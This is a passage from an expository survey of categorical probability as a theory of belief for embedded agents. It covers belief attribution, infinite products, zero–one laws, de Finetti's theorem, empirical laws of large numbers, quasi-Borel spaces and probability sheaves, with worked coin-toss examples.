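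The test is too strict for noisy systems because it depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues show that if every state can follow every other under every input, all states must carry the same belief. A counter with a finite range that jumps to a random value once in a trillion steps would therefore have no meaningful beliefs, although in practice it would be nearly indistinguishable from one that never jumps.

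So the existence of an interpretation proves little. The equation is informative when someone has fixed the supposed world in advance, because whether a given register can represent beliefs about a given coin then has a definite answer. McGregor and colleagues claim only "as-if" agency and stay neutral on whether true agents need something more. In their view, the attributed beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, though the regularities that make an attribution possible are real features of the system's dynamics. Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others, and McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot yet rank attributions in that way. The framework also cannot represent someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but not that the square of their number is 49, so it doesn't help with uncertainty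 about mathematics.

The account solves one problem for embedded agents, which is how an agent can have beliefs about a world far larger than itself. The supposed world is part of the interpretation, so the agent does not have to store it, but someone else has to supply it. An observer who knows the machine's dynamics can use the theory to work out which beliefs are permissible to attribute to the machine, but the theory has no rules for what the machine itself should believe.

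### The boundary between agent and world

All these definitions start with the agent already separated from its surroundings. A machine comes with a set of states and a set of inputs, and the world can affect it only through the inputs. Biehl and Virgo take the system as given, but note that the general question may require an account of how to pick out a candidate system from a causally closed universe. In the good regulator paper, the observer draws the boundary before choosing the goal and the regulating set. A closed world is just a set of states with an update rule, and there may be many ways to write that set as a product of "agent" and "environment". The axioms of Markov categories do not single out one of these ways, because they describe how to combine objects that are already given.

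Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every division and every goal at once, or score them numerically. Biology might also favour some choices, such as defining the good set as the states in which the system still exists.

The consistency equation works badly for agents that can break, as anything made of ordinary matter can. Suppose that at every step, whatever the input, the machine has some small chance of falling into one particular broken state. The equation requires that state to carry the correct posterior for every history that could have led to it, so all those posteriors must be equal. Every working state that the machine can enter on an input it thought possible must then carry that same belief, which makes the interpretation trivial. An obvious repair is to leave the broken state uninterpreted. Virgo and colleagues mention such partial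 interpretations as a way to handle inputs the machine thought impossible, but they do not develop them.

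## Learning from an endless sequence of observations

Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The consistency equation of the previous section tests the agent's beliefs one step at a time. To ask whether the agent will ever find the bias, we need an object whose values are endless sequences of tosses. The axioms of a Markov category do not supply such an object, because they only let us combine finitely many objects.

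### Infinite products

Fritz and Rischel (2020), in *Infinite products and zero–one laws in categorical probability*, define the missing object through its finite parts. Let $X$ be the type of a single toss, and let $X^F$ be the product of the copies of $X$ for a finite set $F$ of tosses. An *infinite tensor product* $X^{\mathbb{N}}$ comes with maps $\pi_F: X^{\mathbb{N}} \to X^F$ that read off finite stretches. Each kernel $f: A \to X^{\mathbb{N}}$ must correspond to exactly one family of kernels

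$$f_F: A \to X^F, \qquad f_F = \pi_F \circ f,$$

whose members agree with one another when one deletes tosses. The same must hold when some other object $Y$ stands beside the sequence, which ensures that adding one more factor to an infinite product gives another infinite product. The product is a *Kolmogorov product* if every $\pi_F$ is deterministic, so that reading off ten tosses adds no noise.

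A belief about the endless sequence therefore amounts to consistent beliefs about all its finite stretches. For probability measures on standard Borel spaces, this is Kolmogorov's extension theorem. Fritz and Rischel use the theorem's statement as a definition, so measure theory is needed only to prove that BorelStoch satisfies it for countably many factors.

FinStoch has no infinite products, apart from trivial ones. More surprisingly, the category of sets and non-empty subsets lacks them too. An agent that tracks only which sequences of coin tosses are possible might believe that all of them are, or only those with at least one head. Both beliefs allow every finite string of tosses, because a head can always come later, so the finite parts do not determine the belief. Fritz and Rischel solve this problem by using topological spaces and allowing only closed sets of possibilities. The sequences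 with at least one head do not form a closed set, because the all-tails sequence is a limit of sequences whose first head comes later and later.

### Zero–one laws

No finite number of tosses affects whether heads comes up infinitely often. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, such an event has probability 0 or 1 if the tosses are independent. Fritz and Rischel prove the law for every Markov category that has the required infinite product. In their version, $p: A \to X^{\mathbb{N}}$ is a kernel whose outputs are independent given the input, and $s: X^{\mathbb{N}} \to T$ is a deterministic map from the sequence to the answer to some question about it. If the answer is independent of every finite block of outputs, given the input, then $s \circ p$ is deterministic. When there is no input, the proof goes as follows.

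1. Treat the answer as one more factor. The object $X^{\mathbb{N}} \otimes T$ is itself a Kolmogorov product, made of all the tosses and the answer.
2. Draw a sequence from $p$, copy it, and apply $s$ to one copy. In the resulting joint state, every finite block of tosses is independent of the answer.
3. The finite parts of a state on a Kolmogorov product determine the whole state, so the answer is independent of the entire sequence: $(\mathrm{id} \otimes s) \circ \mathrm{copy} \circ p = p \otimes (s \circ p)$.
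4. Apply $s$ to the remaining copy of the sequence as well. Since $s$ is deterministic, it slides through the copy map, and the equation becomes

$$\mathrm{copy} \circ (s \circ p) = (s \circ p) \otimes (s \circ p).$$

This is the definition of a deterministic state. For a yes-or-no answer in BorelStoch, the probability of "yes" must therefore equal its own square, as with the copied coin. The answer is a function of the sequence and also independent of it, so the answer cannot vary.

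The version of Kolmogorov's zero-one law with an input applies to learning. Let $A$ be the interval $[0,1]$ of possible biases, and let $p$ toss a coin of the given bias forever. For an agent that does not know the bias, the tosses are not independent, because each head makes it expect more heads. But they are independent given the bias, so by the law, any event that is unaffected by changing finitely many tosses has probability 0 or 1 given the bias. For example, the long-run proportion of heads exceeds 0.6 with probability 1 if the bias is above 0.6 and with probability 0 otherwise, so an agent with a uniform prior over the bias gives this event probability 0.4.

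The law of Hewitt and Savage covers more questions, but it assumes that the tosses are identically distributed as well as independent. It applies to any question whose answer stays the same when finitely many tosses are rearranged, such as "Do heads and tails draw level infinitely often?" Altering a single toss can change the answer to this question, but swapping two tosses leaves all later totals unchanged. The proof needs an extra axiom, *causality*. Suppose one runs $f$ and then $g$, and continuing with either $h_1$ or $h_2$ gives the same joint distribution of $g$'s output and what follows. Causality requires that the joint distributions still agree when the output of $f$ is included. Fritz and Rischel use this axiom to show that the odd-numbered tosses alone almost surely give the same answer as the even-numbered tosses alone. These two halves are independent, so the answer is again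 independent of itself.

The classical version of Kolmogorov's law holds for all measurable spaces, but the synthetic version yields it only for standard Borel spaces. Fritz and Rischel leave open whether some other Markov category would yield the rest. The synthetic version also applies outside probability. In the topological category of closed sets, it shows that a continuous function from an infinite product to a Hausdorff space must be constant if it is independent of every finite set of its inputs. The Hewitt–Savage law doesn't carry over to that category because causality fails there.

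### Beliefs that ignore order

So far the set-up has included the coin's bias, but Bruno de Finetti held that an agent needs only an *exchangeable* belief about the sequence of tosses, meaning one that does not change when one rearranges finitely many tosses. He proved that an agent with an exchangeable belief about an endless sequence of tosses behaves exactly as if it thought the coin had a fixed, unknown bias.

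Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021), in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*, prove a synthetic version. They assume that the Markov category has conditionals, countable Kolmogorov powers (products of copies of one object), and distribution objects that respect almost sure equality. Let $\mathrm{samp}^{(\mathbb{N})}: PX \to X^{\mathbb{N}}$ be the map that copies a distribution endlessly and samples once from each copy. A kernel $p: A \to X^{\mathbb{N}}$ is then exchangeable if and only if there is a kernel $\mu: A \to PX$ with

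$$p = \mathrm{samp}^{(\mathbb{N})} \circ \mu.$$

In BorelStoch, with no input, this becomes the classical formula

$$p(S_1 \times \dots \times S_n) = \int_{PX} q(S_1) \cdots q(S_n)\, \mu(dq).$$

For a coin, $q$ is just a bias $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is a prior over biases. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform and the agent sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. The probability of those ten results in the order in which they came is

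$$\int_0^1 \theta^7 (1-\theta)^3\, d\theta = \frac{7!\,3!}{11!} = \frac{1}{1320}.$$

The probability of the same ten results followed by another head is $8!\,3!/12! = 1/1980$. The agent's probability for heads on the eleventh toss is this number divided by the probability of the ten results alone, $(1/1980)/(1/1320) = 1320/1980 = 8/12$.

An agent can reach the same figure without any idea of a bias. Pólya's urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same kind. After seven heads and three tails, the urn holds 8 balls marked "heads" out of 12. The urn follows the same rule as the machine in the previous section that counts heads and tails separately, starting both counts at 1. The draws are exchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem explains why an observer can interpret those counts as beliefs about a bias.

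The synthetic proof constructs the bias from the sequence. It starts with a conditional of the first toss given all the others, which Fritz and colleagues call the tail conditional. Exchangeability implies that dropping the first toss from its input almost surely leaves this conditional unchanged, and therefore so does dropping any finite number of tosses. If one then splits off the tosses one by one, each depends on the remaining ones only through the tail conditional, so all of them are independent samples from it. Turning the tail conditional into a deterministic map $X^{\mathbb{N}} \to PX$ and applying it to the sequence gives $\mu$.

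The theorem requires an endless sequence. If an agent draws both balls from a bag containing one red and one blue, the two orders are equally likely, so its belief is exchangeable, but the draws never match. Two tosses of a coin with bias $\theta$ match with probability $\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2$, which is at least one half for every $\theta$, so no prior over biases gives the same belief as the bag. An agent that expects a last observation can therefore have exchangeable beliefs that don't come from any prior over biases.

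Because $p$ may have an input, the synthetic theorem also covers exchangeable kernels. If the agent's belief depends measurably on a parameter, the prior over biases can be chosen to depend measurably on it too. Fritz and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of this result. *The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) gives a weaker form, in which the hidden cause is a value of some object $A$, not necessarily $PX$, and a kernel $A \to X$ produces the tosses.

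Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent that doesn't know how its world works. An agent with an exchangeable belief makes the same prediction after any two records with the same counts, so it will miss a strict alternation of heads and tails, as the register in the previous section did.

### Long-run frequencies

De Finetti's theorem describes what the agent believes, but it doesn't show that the tosses will reveal the bias. Showing that requires a law of large numbers, which involves limits, and the axioms of a Markov category do not refer to limits. *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda et al., 2026) solves this problem by treating the passage to the limit as a single map. This map, an *empirical sampling morphism* $\mathrm{es}: X^{\mathbb{N}} \to X$, takes an endless sequence and returns a random element drawn according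 to the sequence's long-run frequencies. If two thirds of the tosses are heads in the long run, it returns heads with probability two thirds.

Some sequences have no long-run frequencies. If heads and tails alternate in runs, each twice as long as the one before, the proportion of heads keeps rising and falling and never converges. The paper therefore uses *quasi-Markov categories*, in which a map may be undefined on some inputs, but for any given input it either always returns an output or never does.

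The map $\mathrm{es}$ has to satisfy two axioms. *Permutation invariance* requires that rearranging finitely many tosses makes no difference to its output. *Empirical adequacy* concerns an agent with an exchangeable belief about a sequence. Replace the sequence by endless independent samples from its own frequencies, and the agent's belief must stay the same, including any correlation with a further variable. Fritz and colleagues also assume countable Kolmogorov products and three technical conditions, but neither conditionals nor distribution objects. Instead they prove that distribution objects exist, and that

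$$\mathrm{es}^\sharp \circ \mathrm{samp}^{(\mathbb{N})} = \mathrm{id}_{PX},$$

where $\mathrm{es}^\sharp: X^{\mathbb{N}} \to PX$ returns the frequencies themselves instead of a sample from them. In words, if one picks a distribution, samples from it forever and reads off the frequencies, one gets the distribution back.

The law of large numbers is now a short calculation. Let $p$ be the distribution of one toss, and $p^{(\mathbb{N})}$ the state that repeats it independently forever. Then

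$$\mathrm{es}^\sharp \circ p^{(\mathbb{N})} = \mathrm{es}^\sharp \circ \mathrm{samp}^{(\mathbb{N})} \circ p^\sharp = p^\sharp,$$

so the frequencies almost surely equal the true probabilities. For real-valued observations in BorelStoch, this yields the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, according to which the proportion of observations at or below $t$ converges to its probability, uniformly in $t$. Taking the mean of both sides yields the strong law of large numbers for any quantity whose absolute value has a finite expectation.

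The calculation is short because the axioms already contain much of the result. Fritz and colleagues acknowledge that empirical adequacy has conditional independence built into it, whereas the 2021 paper had to prove it. The remaining work is to construct $\mathrm{es}$ in measure theory, which involves some arbitrary choices. For real numbers, one cannot require a frequency for every measurable set, because a sequence whose values are all different has frequency 1 on the set of its own values but frequency 0 at each of them, which is impossible for a probability measure. So the paper requires frequencies only for intervals, with uniform convergence. The sequence $-1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac13, \dots$ then has an empirical distribution, concentrated at 0, but $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ has none. The strong law needs a stricter rule, because the running average can fail to converge even when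 the frequencies converge. This happens in a sequence of ones in which every term whose position $n$ is a power of two is replaced by $n+1$, although the long-run frequency of the value 1 is 100%.

For an agent with an exchangeable belief $f$, the prior over biases is $\mathrm{es}^\sharp \circ f$. Its uncertainty about the bias is the same as its uncertainty about the long-run frequency. This also settles whether the synthetic assumptions can make the prior unique, which the 2021 paper had to leave open. Fritz and colleagues also show that $\mathrm{es}$ is a conditional of any one toss given all the others. An agent that had seen every other toss could therefore predict the missing one from the frequency alone.

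The agent can still end up with the wrong belief. For example, the register from the previous section allows only the biases 1/4 and 3/4. If the coin's actual bias is 0.6, the proportion of heads converges to 0.6 by the strong law, but the probability that the register assigns to a bias of 3/4 approaches 1.

### How fast the agent learns

An embedded agent acts after finitely many observations, so it needs to know how far its estimate is likely to be from the limit. None of these synthetic theorems gives a rate of convergence. The number of tosses does not appear in them, because $\mathrm{es}$ takes the whole sequence at once.

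Rates do occur in the measure-theoretic appendix of Fritz and colleagues. For exchangeable observations between 0 and 1, let $S_n/n$ be the average of the first $n$. They prove that

$$P\left(\left|\frac{S_n}{n} - \frac{S_m}{m}\right| > \varepsilon\right) \leq \frac{C}{\varepsilon^6 \min(m,n)^3}$$

for a universal constant $C$, and a similar bound, with a square in place of the cube, for the whole distribution of real-valued observations. They use these bounds only to show that the frequencies almost surely settle, so that $\mathrm{es}$ is defined on almost every sequence. Once that is established, the synthetic proofs have no further use for them.

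In the coin example, we can calculate how fast the agent learns. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.13 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and about 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000. These numbers come from the integral over $\theta$, and nothing in the axioms corresponds to them. The synthetic form of Kolmogorov's law, for example, also holds in the topological category of closed sets, where there are no probabilities, so its hypotheses alone cannot yield a rate. Fritz and colleagues mention a different approach, due to Perrone, that puts a topology on the kernels between two objects so that convergence makes sense inside the category. A rate would also require a distance between kernels.

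### How much of measure theory the axioms recover

BorelStoch has so far been the model where synthetic theorems become familiar ones. One can also ask whether it follows from conditions that do not mention measures. One approach is to start with finite probability and add infinite products. Lorenzin and Zanasi (2025) show in *Approaching the Continuous from the Discrete* how to add these products to a category without adding more than they require. Applied to FinStoch with countably many factors, their construction gives a category containing the space $2^{\mathbb{N}}$ of endless binary sequences and every probability measure on it. Since real numbers can be encoded as binary sequences, this covers every probability measure on the real line. But the kernels in this category are all *locally constant*, meaning that the probabilities for any finite number of output digits depend on only finitely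 many input digits. Most measurable functions are not locally constant, so the category is much smaller than BorelStoch.

In *The Universal Property of Measure-Theoretic Probability*, Rischel (2025) found conditions that give all of it. The paper proves that BorelStoch is *initial* among the Markov categories that have a fair coin and countable Kolmogorov products and are countably extensive and Boolean. This means that there is essentially one structure-preserving map from BorelStoch into any other such category.

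A *fair coin* is a state on the two-element object that satisfies two equations. Swapping heads and tails leaves it unchanged, and so does swapping the outcomes "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" when one tosses twice. Neither equation contains the number one half, and in the category of sets and non-empty subsets, the belief that both sides are possible also satisfies them. A category can still have at most one fair coin. Suppose there were two, and one tossed both and reported whether they differed. Flipping a fair coin over doesn't change its distribution, so the report would have the same distribution as the first coin and the same distribution as the second. The two coins would therefore have the same distribution.

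*Countable Kolmogorov products* make it possible to model an infinite sequence of tosses of the coin. A Markov category is *countably extensive* if it has countable disjoint unions that behave as they do for sets. In particular, a deterministic map into a union splits its domain into the parts that land in each piece. The category is *Boolean* if every part of an object has a complement, so that whether a value lies in the part has a deterministic answer. Categories of continuous maps usually fail this condition, because the answer jumps at the edge of the part. Rischel suggests that conditionals bring the same difficulty. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a point is drawn from a region or from the whole space. If someone sees only the point and infers which it was drawn from, their inference will change abruptly at the region's edge. Rischel offers this as an observation, not as a proof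 that conditionals require the Boolean condition.

The proof relies on a theorem by Chen that characterises standard Borel spaces and measurable functions in a similar way, without randomness. Any kernel $A \to B$ in BorelStoch can be written as a measurable function of the input and an endless string of fair tosses. Chen's theorem determines what the required map sends the function to, and the uniqueness of the fair coin determines what it sends the tosses to, so at most one such map can exist. The harder part is to show that different ways of writing the same kernel lead to the same result.

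To get other probabilities from the fair coin, toss it until the first head, and use the number of tosses to pick a binary digit of the bias one wants. In binary, 8/12 is 0.101010…, so the rule is to report heads if the first head came on an odd-numbered toss, which has probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \dots = \tfrac23.$$

This works only if a head is certain to come, which Rischel derives from the synthetic zero–one law. Under that law, the question of whether there are only finitely many heads has a settled answer, and so does the same question about tails. The two answers must agree by symmetry, and an endless sequence cannot have finitely many of both, so both answers are no.

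The theorem thus recovers real-valued probabilities, measurable kernels and their equations from conditions stated without them. A statement such as "this probability is below one in a thousand" has a meaning here that it lacks in a bare Markov category, so one could at least formulate a rate of learning. But the plain axioms contribute little to this result. In Chen's theorem, countable products, countable unions and complements together provide much of the structure of a σ-algebra (the family of events in Kolmogorov's definition). Someone who doubts that an agent's beliefs should range over all measurable events will have the same doubt about the Boolean condition.

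### More than countably many observations

BorelStoch only has Kolmogorov products of countably many objects. These are enough to model an endless sequence of coin flips, but not a separate random reading at every instant of continuous time. Rischel points out that the space of all records of such readings is not standard Borel, although the space of continuous records is. Priors over functions have the same limit. In 2025, Fritz and Lorenzin introduced BaireStoch, a category that contains BorelStoch and has Kolmogorov products of any size. It isn't Boolean in Rischel's sense, and Rischel only conjectures a universal property for it.

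Moss and Staton (2026), in *A causal Markov category with Kolmogorov products*, describe another category that has products of any size. It also satisfies causality, which answers a question Fritz and Rischel had posed. Its objects are *Stone spaces*, such as $2^{\mathbb{N}}$, which are limits of finite sets. Stone spaces correspond to Boolean algebras, so the category also has a use in logic. As in Lorenzin and Zanasi's category, kernels must be locally constant. This means that for each set of outputs defined by finitely many digits, one can divide the inputs into finitely many sets, also defined by finitely many digits, so that every input in the same set gives the output set the same probability.

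This restriction excludes some ordinary kernels. Moss and Staton give the example of a kernel $b: 2^{\mathbb{N}} \to 2$ that reads an endless binary sequence $x_0, x_1, \dots$ as a number and tosses a coin with that bias:

$$b(\text{heads} \mid x) = \sum_{i \in \mathbb{N}} 2^{-i-1} x_i.$$

Every digit of the input affects the probability of heads, however slightly, so no finite number of digits determines that probability. The excluded kernel is the one that relates an unknown bias to a toss.

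De Finetti's theorem fails as a result. The agent's exchangeable belief with a uniform prior is a probability measure on $2^{\mathbb{N}}$, and the category contains every such measure. But a locally constant kernel from a Stone space to a coin toss can use only finitely many different biases, and a uniform prior needs infinitely many. The weaker form of the theorem, which lets the hidden cause take values in any object, also fails.

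Conditionals are limited too. Moss and Staton prove that conditionals exist when the input and the observation come from finite sets, while the unknown may come from any Stone space. Their example shows that this does not hold in general. Tossing a fair coin forever gives the binary digits of a bias, and a second coin with that bias is then tossed once. The joint state belongs to the category, but the conditional of the toss given the digits would have to be $b$, which does not. An agent in this category can still condition on ten tosses, since that is a finite observation, and predict the eleventh with probability 8/12. But it cannot derive the prediction from a kernel that takes the bias and returns a toss.

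## A prior over every function or every program

An agent that doesn't know how its surroundings work needs a prior over laws, whereas one that knows it is watching coin tosses needs only a prior over a single number, the coin's bias. A law might be a function that takes a time or a dial setting and returns a reading, or a program that prints the agent's observations one after another. The class of all functions from reals to reals is too large for measure theory. The class of all programs is small enough, but some programs run forever without printing anything, and no agent can tell in general which ones will.

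### Why the functions have no measurable space

A prior over functions is useful only if the agent can apply the unknown function to an input. If it is unsure of the law $f$ and also of the setting $x$, it needs a distribution for $f(x)$. The evaluation map

$$\mathrm{ev}: F \times \mathbb{R} \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad \mathrm{ev}(f, x) = f(x)$$

therefore has to be measurable, where $F$ is the set of functions together with some σ-algebra. Aumann, in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces* (1961), proved that if $F$ contains all measurable functions, no σ-algebra on $F$ makes evaluation measurable. Adding events doesn't help, because evaluation fails even when every subset of $F$ counts as an event.

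The proof relies on counting the steps needed to build each Borel set. The Borel sets are the events on the real line, and one builds them from intervals with rational endpoints by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The number of steps can be infinite, so one counts with the countable ordinals, which start with the whole numbers and continue past them. For every countable ordinal $\alpha$, some Borel set needs more than $\alpha$ steps.

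Now suppose evaluation were measurable. The pairs $(f,x)$ with $f(x) = 1$ would then form an event in $F \times \mathbb{R}$, and one could build this event from rectangles in $\alpha$ steps for some countable ordinal $\alpha$. For each fixed $f$, the same steps would build the set of all $x$ with $f(x)=1$ from intervals. Every Borel set has this form, since $f$ can be the function that is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. So $\alpha$ steps would be enough to build every Borel set, which is false.

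Aumann proved that a smaller class $F$ of measurable functions has a suitable σ-algebra exactly when a single countable ordinal bounds the complexity of all its members. The continuous functions qualify, and so does any countable set of measurable functions. There is no largest class that works, because every such class omits some measurable function, and adding that function gives a larger class that also works. An agent in BorelStoch can therefore keep widening its class of hypotheses, but it can't have a prior on a space of all measurable functions.

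### Taking random elements as basic

In measure theory one first says which sets are events and then defines random variables. Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, reverse the order. A *quasi-Borel space* is a set $X$ with a chosen collection of functions $\alpha: \mathbb{R} \to X$, its *random elements*. The real line is the source of all randomness, so one draws a number $r$ from some distribution and gets the random value $\alpha(r)$. The collection has to satisfy three conditions:

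- it contains every constant function;
- if $\alpha$ is a random element and $h: \mathbb{R} \to \mathbb{R}$ is measurable, then $\alpha \circ h$ is a random element;
- if one cuts the line into countably many Borel pieces and uses a different random element on each, the result is a random element.

A map between quasi-Borel spaces is a function that turns random elements into random elements. A probability measure on $X$ is a pair $(\alpha, \mu)$ of a random element and a distribution on the reals. Two pairs count as the same measure if they give the same expected value for every map from $X$ to the reals.

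The space $Y^X$ consists of all maps from $X$ to $Y$. A function $\alpha: \mathbb{R} \to Y^X$ is a random element of $Y^X$ if $(r,x) \mapsto \alpha(r)(x)$ is a map from $\mathbb{R} \times X$ to $Y$. Evaluation is then also a map. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, which concerns the σ-algebra generated by rectangles, because the quasi-Borel product $\mathbb{R}^{\mathbb{R}} \times \mathbb{R}$ has more events than that σ-algebra. Nothing changes on standard Borel spaces, so the resulting Markov category, QBStoch, contains BorelStoch.

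Heunen and colleagues illustrate this with a straight-line fit. The prior draws a slope $s$ and an intercept $b$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and returns the function $f(x) = sx + b$. The data are noisy readings of $f$ at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with values 2.5, 3.8, 4.5, 6.2 and 8.0 and noise of standard deviation 0.5. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalising gives a posterior on $\mathbb{R}^{\mathbb{R}}$. The posterior mean is the line $1.34x + 0.96$, and the estimate of $f(6)$ is about 9.0, give or take 0.5. Heunen and colleagues acknowledge that one could do this calculation with $s$ and $b$ alone, but using a space of functions lets one replace the lines with polynomials, or with programs in a small language, and leave the rest of the model as it is.

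A prior over functions also contains more information than a noisy law. Heunen and colleagues prove that every kernel from $X$ to the reals arises from some prior over deterministic functions. Usually many priors give the same kernel. For example, a kernel might return 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the input. Under one prior for this kernel, a single coin toss sets the output for every input. Under another, the toss sets the output for negative inputs, and all other inputs get the opposite value. An agent that has seen $f(-1) = 1$ expects $f(1) = 1$ under the first prior and $f(1) = 0$ under the second.

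Aumann's argument still limits how much a single prior can cover. A probability measure on $\mathbb{R}^{\mathbb{R}}$ uses one random element $\alpha$, and $(r,x) \mapsto \alpha(r)(x)$ is an ordinary measurable function of two real variables. By the step count above, a single countable ordinal bounds the complexity of all the functions $\alpha(r)$. So each quasi-Borel prior draws its functions from a class that already had a σ-algebra. The quasi-Borel framework adds a single space that contains all these priors, so an agent can mix them, compare them and pass them to other maps without first fixing a bound on complexity.

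*Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) also allows sample spaces other than the real line as the source of randomness, and it drops the condition about cutting the line into pieces.

### A constant that carries information

QBStoch is a Markov category, but it violates an axiom that holds in BorelStoch and even in Stoch. A Markov category is *positive* if, whenever $f: X \to Y$ followed by $g: Y \to Z$ is deterministic,

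$$(g \otimes \mathrm{id}) \circ \mathrm{copy} \circ f = ((g \circ f) \otimes f) \circ \mathrm{copy}.$$

The left side runs $f$ once and keeps both the intermediate and final results. The right side runs $f$ afresh to get the intermediate result. *Dilations and Information Flow Axioms in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is equivalent to the simpler condition that any deterministic output of a map is independent of the other outputs, given the input.

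The condition has this name because negative probabilities break it. In the category of stochastic matrices with negative entries, which also lacks conditionals, positive and negative weights can cancel so that one output is constant yet correlated with another.

Positivity fails in QBStoch even without negative weights. Let $X$ be a secret number drawn from a normal distribution, and let $A$ be a lock, a function that returns "yes" for the input $X$ and "no" for every other number. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (Sabok, Staton and colleagues, 2020) proves that $A$ has the same distribution on the function space as the constant function "no". The lock by itself is therefore deterministic, yet it is correlated with the secret, because $A(X)$ is always "yes", whereas a constant "no" independent of $X$ would always give "no".

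The reason is which sets of functions count as events. Identify a yes-or-no function with the set of inputs it accepts, so that the constant "no" becomes the empty set. An event is then a family $\mathcal{U}$ of Borel sets such that, for every Borel set $B$ in the plane, the numbers $r$ whose vertical slice $B_r$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}$ form a Borel set. The family whose only member is the empty set is not an event, because $B_r$ is empty exactly when $r$ lies outside the projection of $B$, and some Borel sets in the plane have projections that are not Borel. So "this lock never opens" is not an event. Sabok and colleagues show that any event containing the empty set must also contain the one-element set $\{r\}$ for all but countably many $r$. Since a normal distribution gives countable sets probability zero, no event distinguishes the random lock from one that never opens.

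Programmers know this as the *privacy equation*. If a program creates a fresh name, keeps it hidden and only lets other code test whether a given name equals it, the program behaves like one whose test always fails, because no outside code can supply the hidden name. Sabok and colleagues prove that two programs in a small language for creating names have the same meaning in quasi-Borel spaces exactly when no surrounding program can distinguish them, provided their types allow functions of names and truth values but not functions of functions. Fritz and colleagues show that positivity fails in every non-trivial model of name creation that satisfies the privacy equation, including one by Stark that contains no probabilities.

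Because QBStoch lacks positivity, it also lacks causality and conditionals. Every Markov category with conditionals satisfies causality, the axiom behind the Hewitt–Savage law, and Fritz and colleagues prove that causality implies positivity. A direct argument also shows that conditionals fail. A conditional would take a lock and return a distribution for its secret. Since the lock's own distribution is the constant "no", one could rebuild the joint state by taking that constant and drawing a number from the distribution the conditional returns for it, but then the lock would never open.

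The synthetic proof of de Finetti's theorem needs conditionals, so it does not work in QBStoch. Heunen and colleagues instead prove a version of the theorem directly for all quasi-Borel spaces, although the theorem fails for measurable spaces in general.

The loss is limited for an embedded agent, because it learns about a function by trying inputs. Any countable list of guesses misses the secret with probability one, so treating the lock as a constant "no" matches everything the agent could observe. Sabok and colleagues note that the conditionals used in practical statistics still exist. If the observation is a real number and the unknown is a function, both come from the same random number $r$, so one can condition $r$ on the observation in BorelStoch and then apply the random element that produces the function. But the agent can't condition on receiving an entire function as a single observation.

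### Random variables on a growing sample space

Probability textbooks treat a random variable as a function on a sample space $\Omega$, and enlarge $\Omega$ without comment whenever an argument needs another coin. *Probability sheaves*, which Alex Simpson introduced in 2017, turn this habit into a definition. A sheaf assigns to each sample space a set of things one can define using its randomness, with a rule for carrying them over to any extension of that space. For real random variables, the set is

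$$\mathrm{RV}(\mathbb{R})(\Omega) = \{\text{measurable functions } \Omega \to \mathbb{R}\}, \text{ up to almost sure equality.}$$

The sheaf condition requires that anything on a larger space that uses only a smaller space's information come from exactly one thing on the smaller space. For example, if the smaller space provides a random number $\omega_1$ and the larger one adds an independent $\omega_2$, then $\omega_1$ comes from the smaller space but $\omega_1 + \omega_2$ does not, because it also uses $\omega_2$.

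Probability sheaves form a *topos*, a category similar enough to the category of sets to have function spaces and a logic that quantifies over functions and propositions. In *Equivalence and Conditional Independence in Atomic Sheaf Logic*, Simpson (2026) shows that this logic is classical. Equality between random variables means almost sure equality, and equality in distribution is a separate, coarser relation.

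*Random Variables, Conditional Independence and Categories of Abstract Sample Spaces* builds such sheaves from any Markov category with conditionals, so measure theory is only one possible starting point. A sample space is an object with a state on it, and a map between sample spaces is an almost surely deterministic map that preserves the states. A state-preserving map $f$ is almost surely deterministic exactly when its Bayesian inverse $f^\dagger$ satisfies $f \circ f^\dagger = \mathrm{id}$, which means that inferring a cause from an effect and then running $f$ on that cause returns the same effect. The construction gives finite probability spaces when it starts from FinStoch, and non-empty sets and surjections when it starts from sets and non-empty subsets. The second case provides a theory of independence for agents that track only possibilities.

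Ho, Wu and Raad (2026), in *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs*, use probability sheaves to interpret a programming language with functions and continuous distributions. Sampling a number extends the sample space from $\Omega$ to $\Omega \times [0,1]$ and returns the new coordinate. Their logic has a rule stating that the new number is uniform and independent of the variables sampled before it. One of their examples is the Box–Muller transform, which turns two uniform numbers $x$ and $y$ into

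$$\sqrt{-2\ln x}\,\cos(2\pi y), \qquad \sqrt{-2 \ln x}\,\sin(2\pi y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are independent, the two outputs are independent and normal. If both inputs are the same number, the outputs are dependent. One can state both facts in the logic and use them as assumptions about a function inside a larger proof.

The privacy equation fails here. Ho and colleagues prove that two sampled results are equal exactly when they agree on some common larger sample space. Any such space contains the secret $X$, and applying the lock to $X$ gives "yes", so the random lock is not equal to the constant "no". One can also check that positivity holds. If a sampled value has the distribution of a fixed value $c$, it agrees with $c$ on some larger space, so by the sheaf condition it equals $c$ on the original space too and carries no information about anything else.

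But the function spaces of this topos contain more than functions from numbers to numbers. For example, the rule that takes a random variable to its mean (or to zero, if the mean doesn't exist) is a map from $\mathrm{RV}(\mathbb{R})$ to itself. It sends a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1 to the constant $\tfrac12$, a value the toss never takes. The output of such a law depends on the distribution of a reading, not on the reading itself. An agent that wants a prior over ordinary laws has to exclude such maps explicitly.

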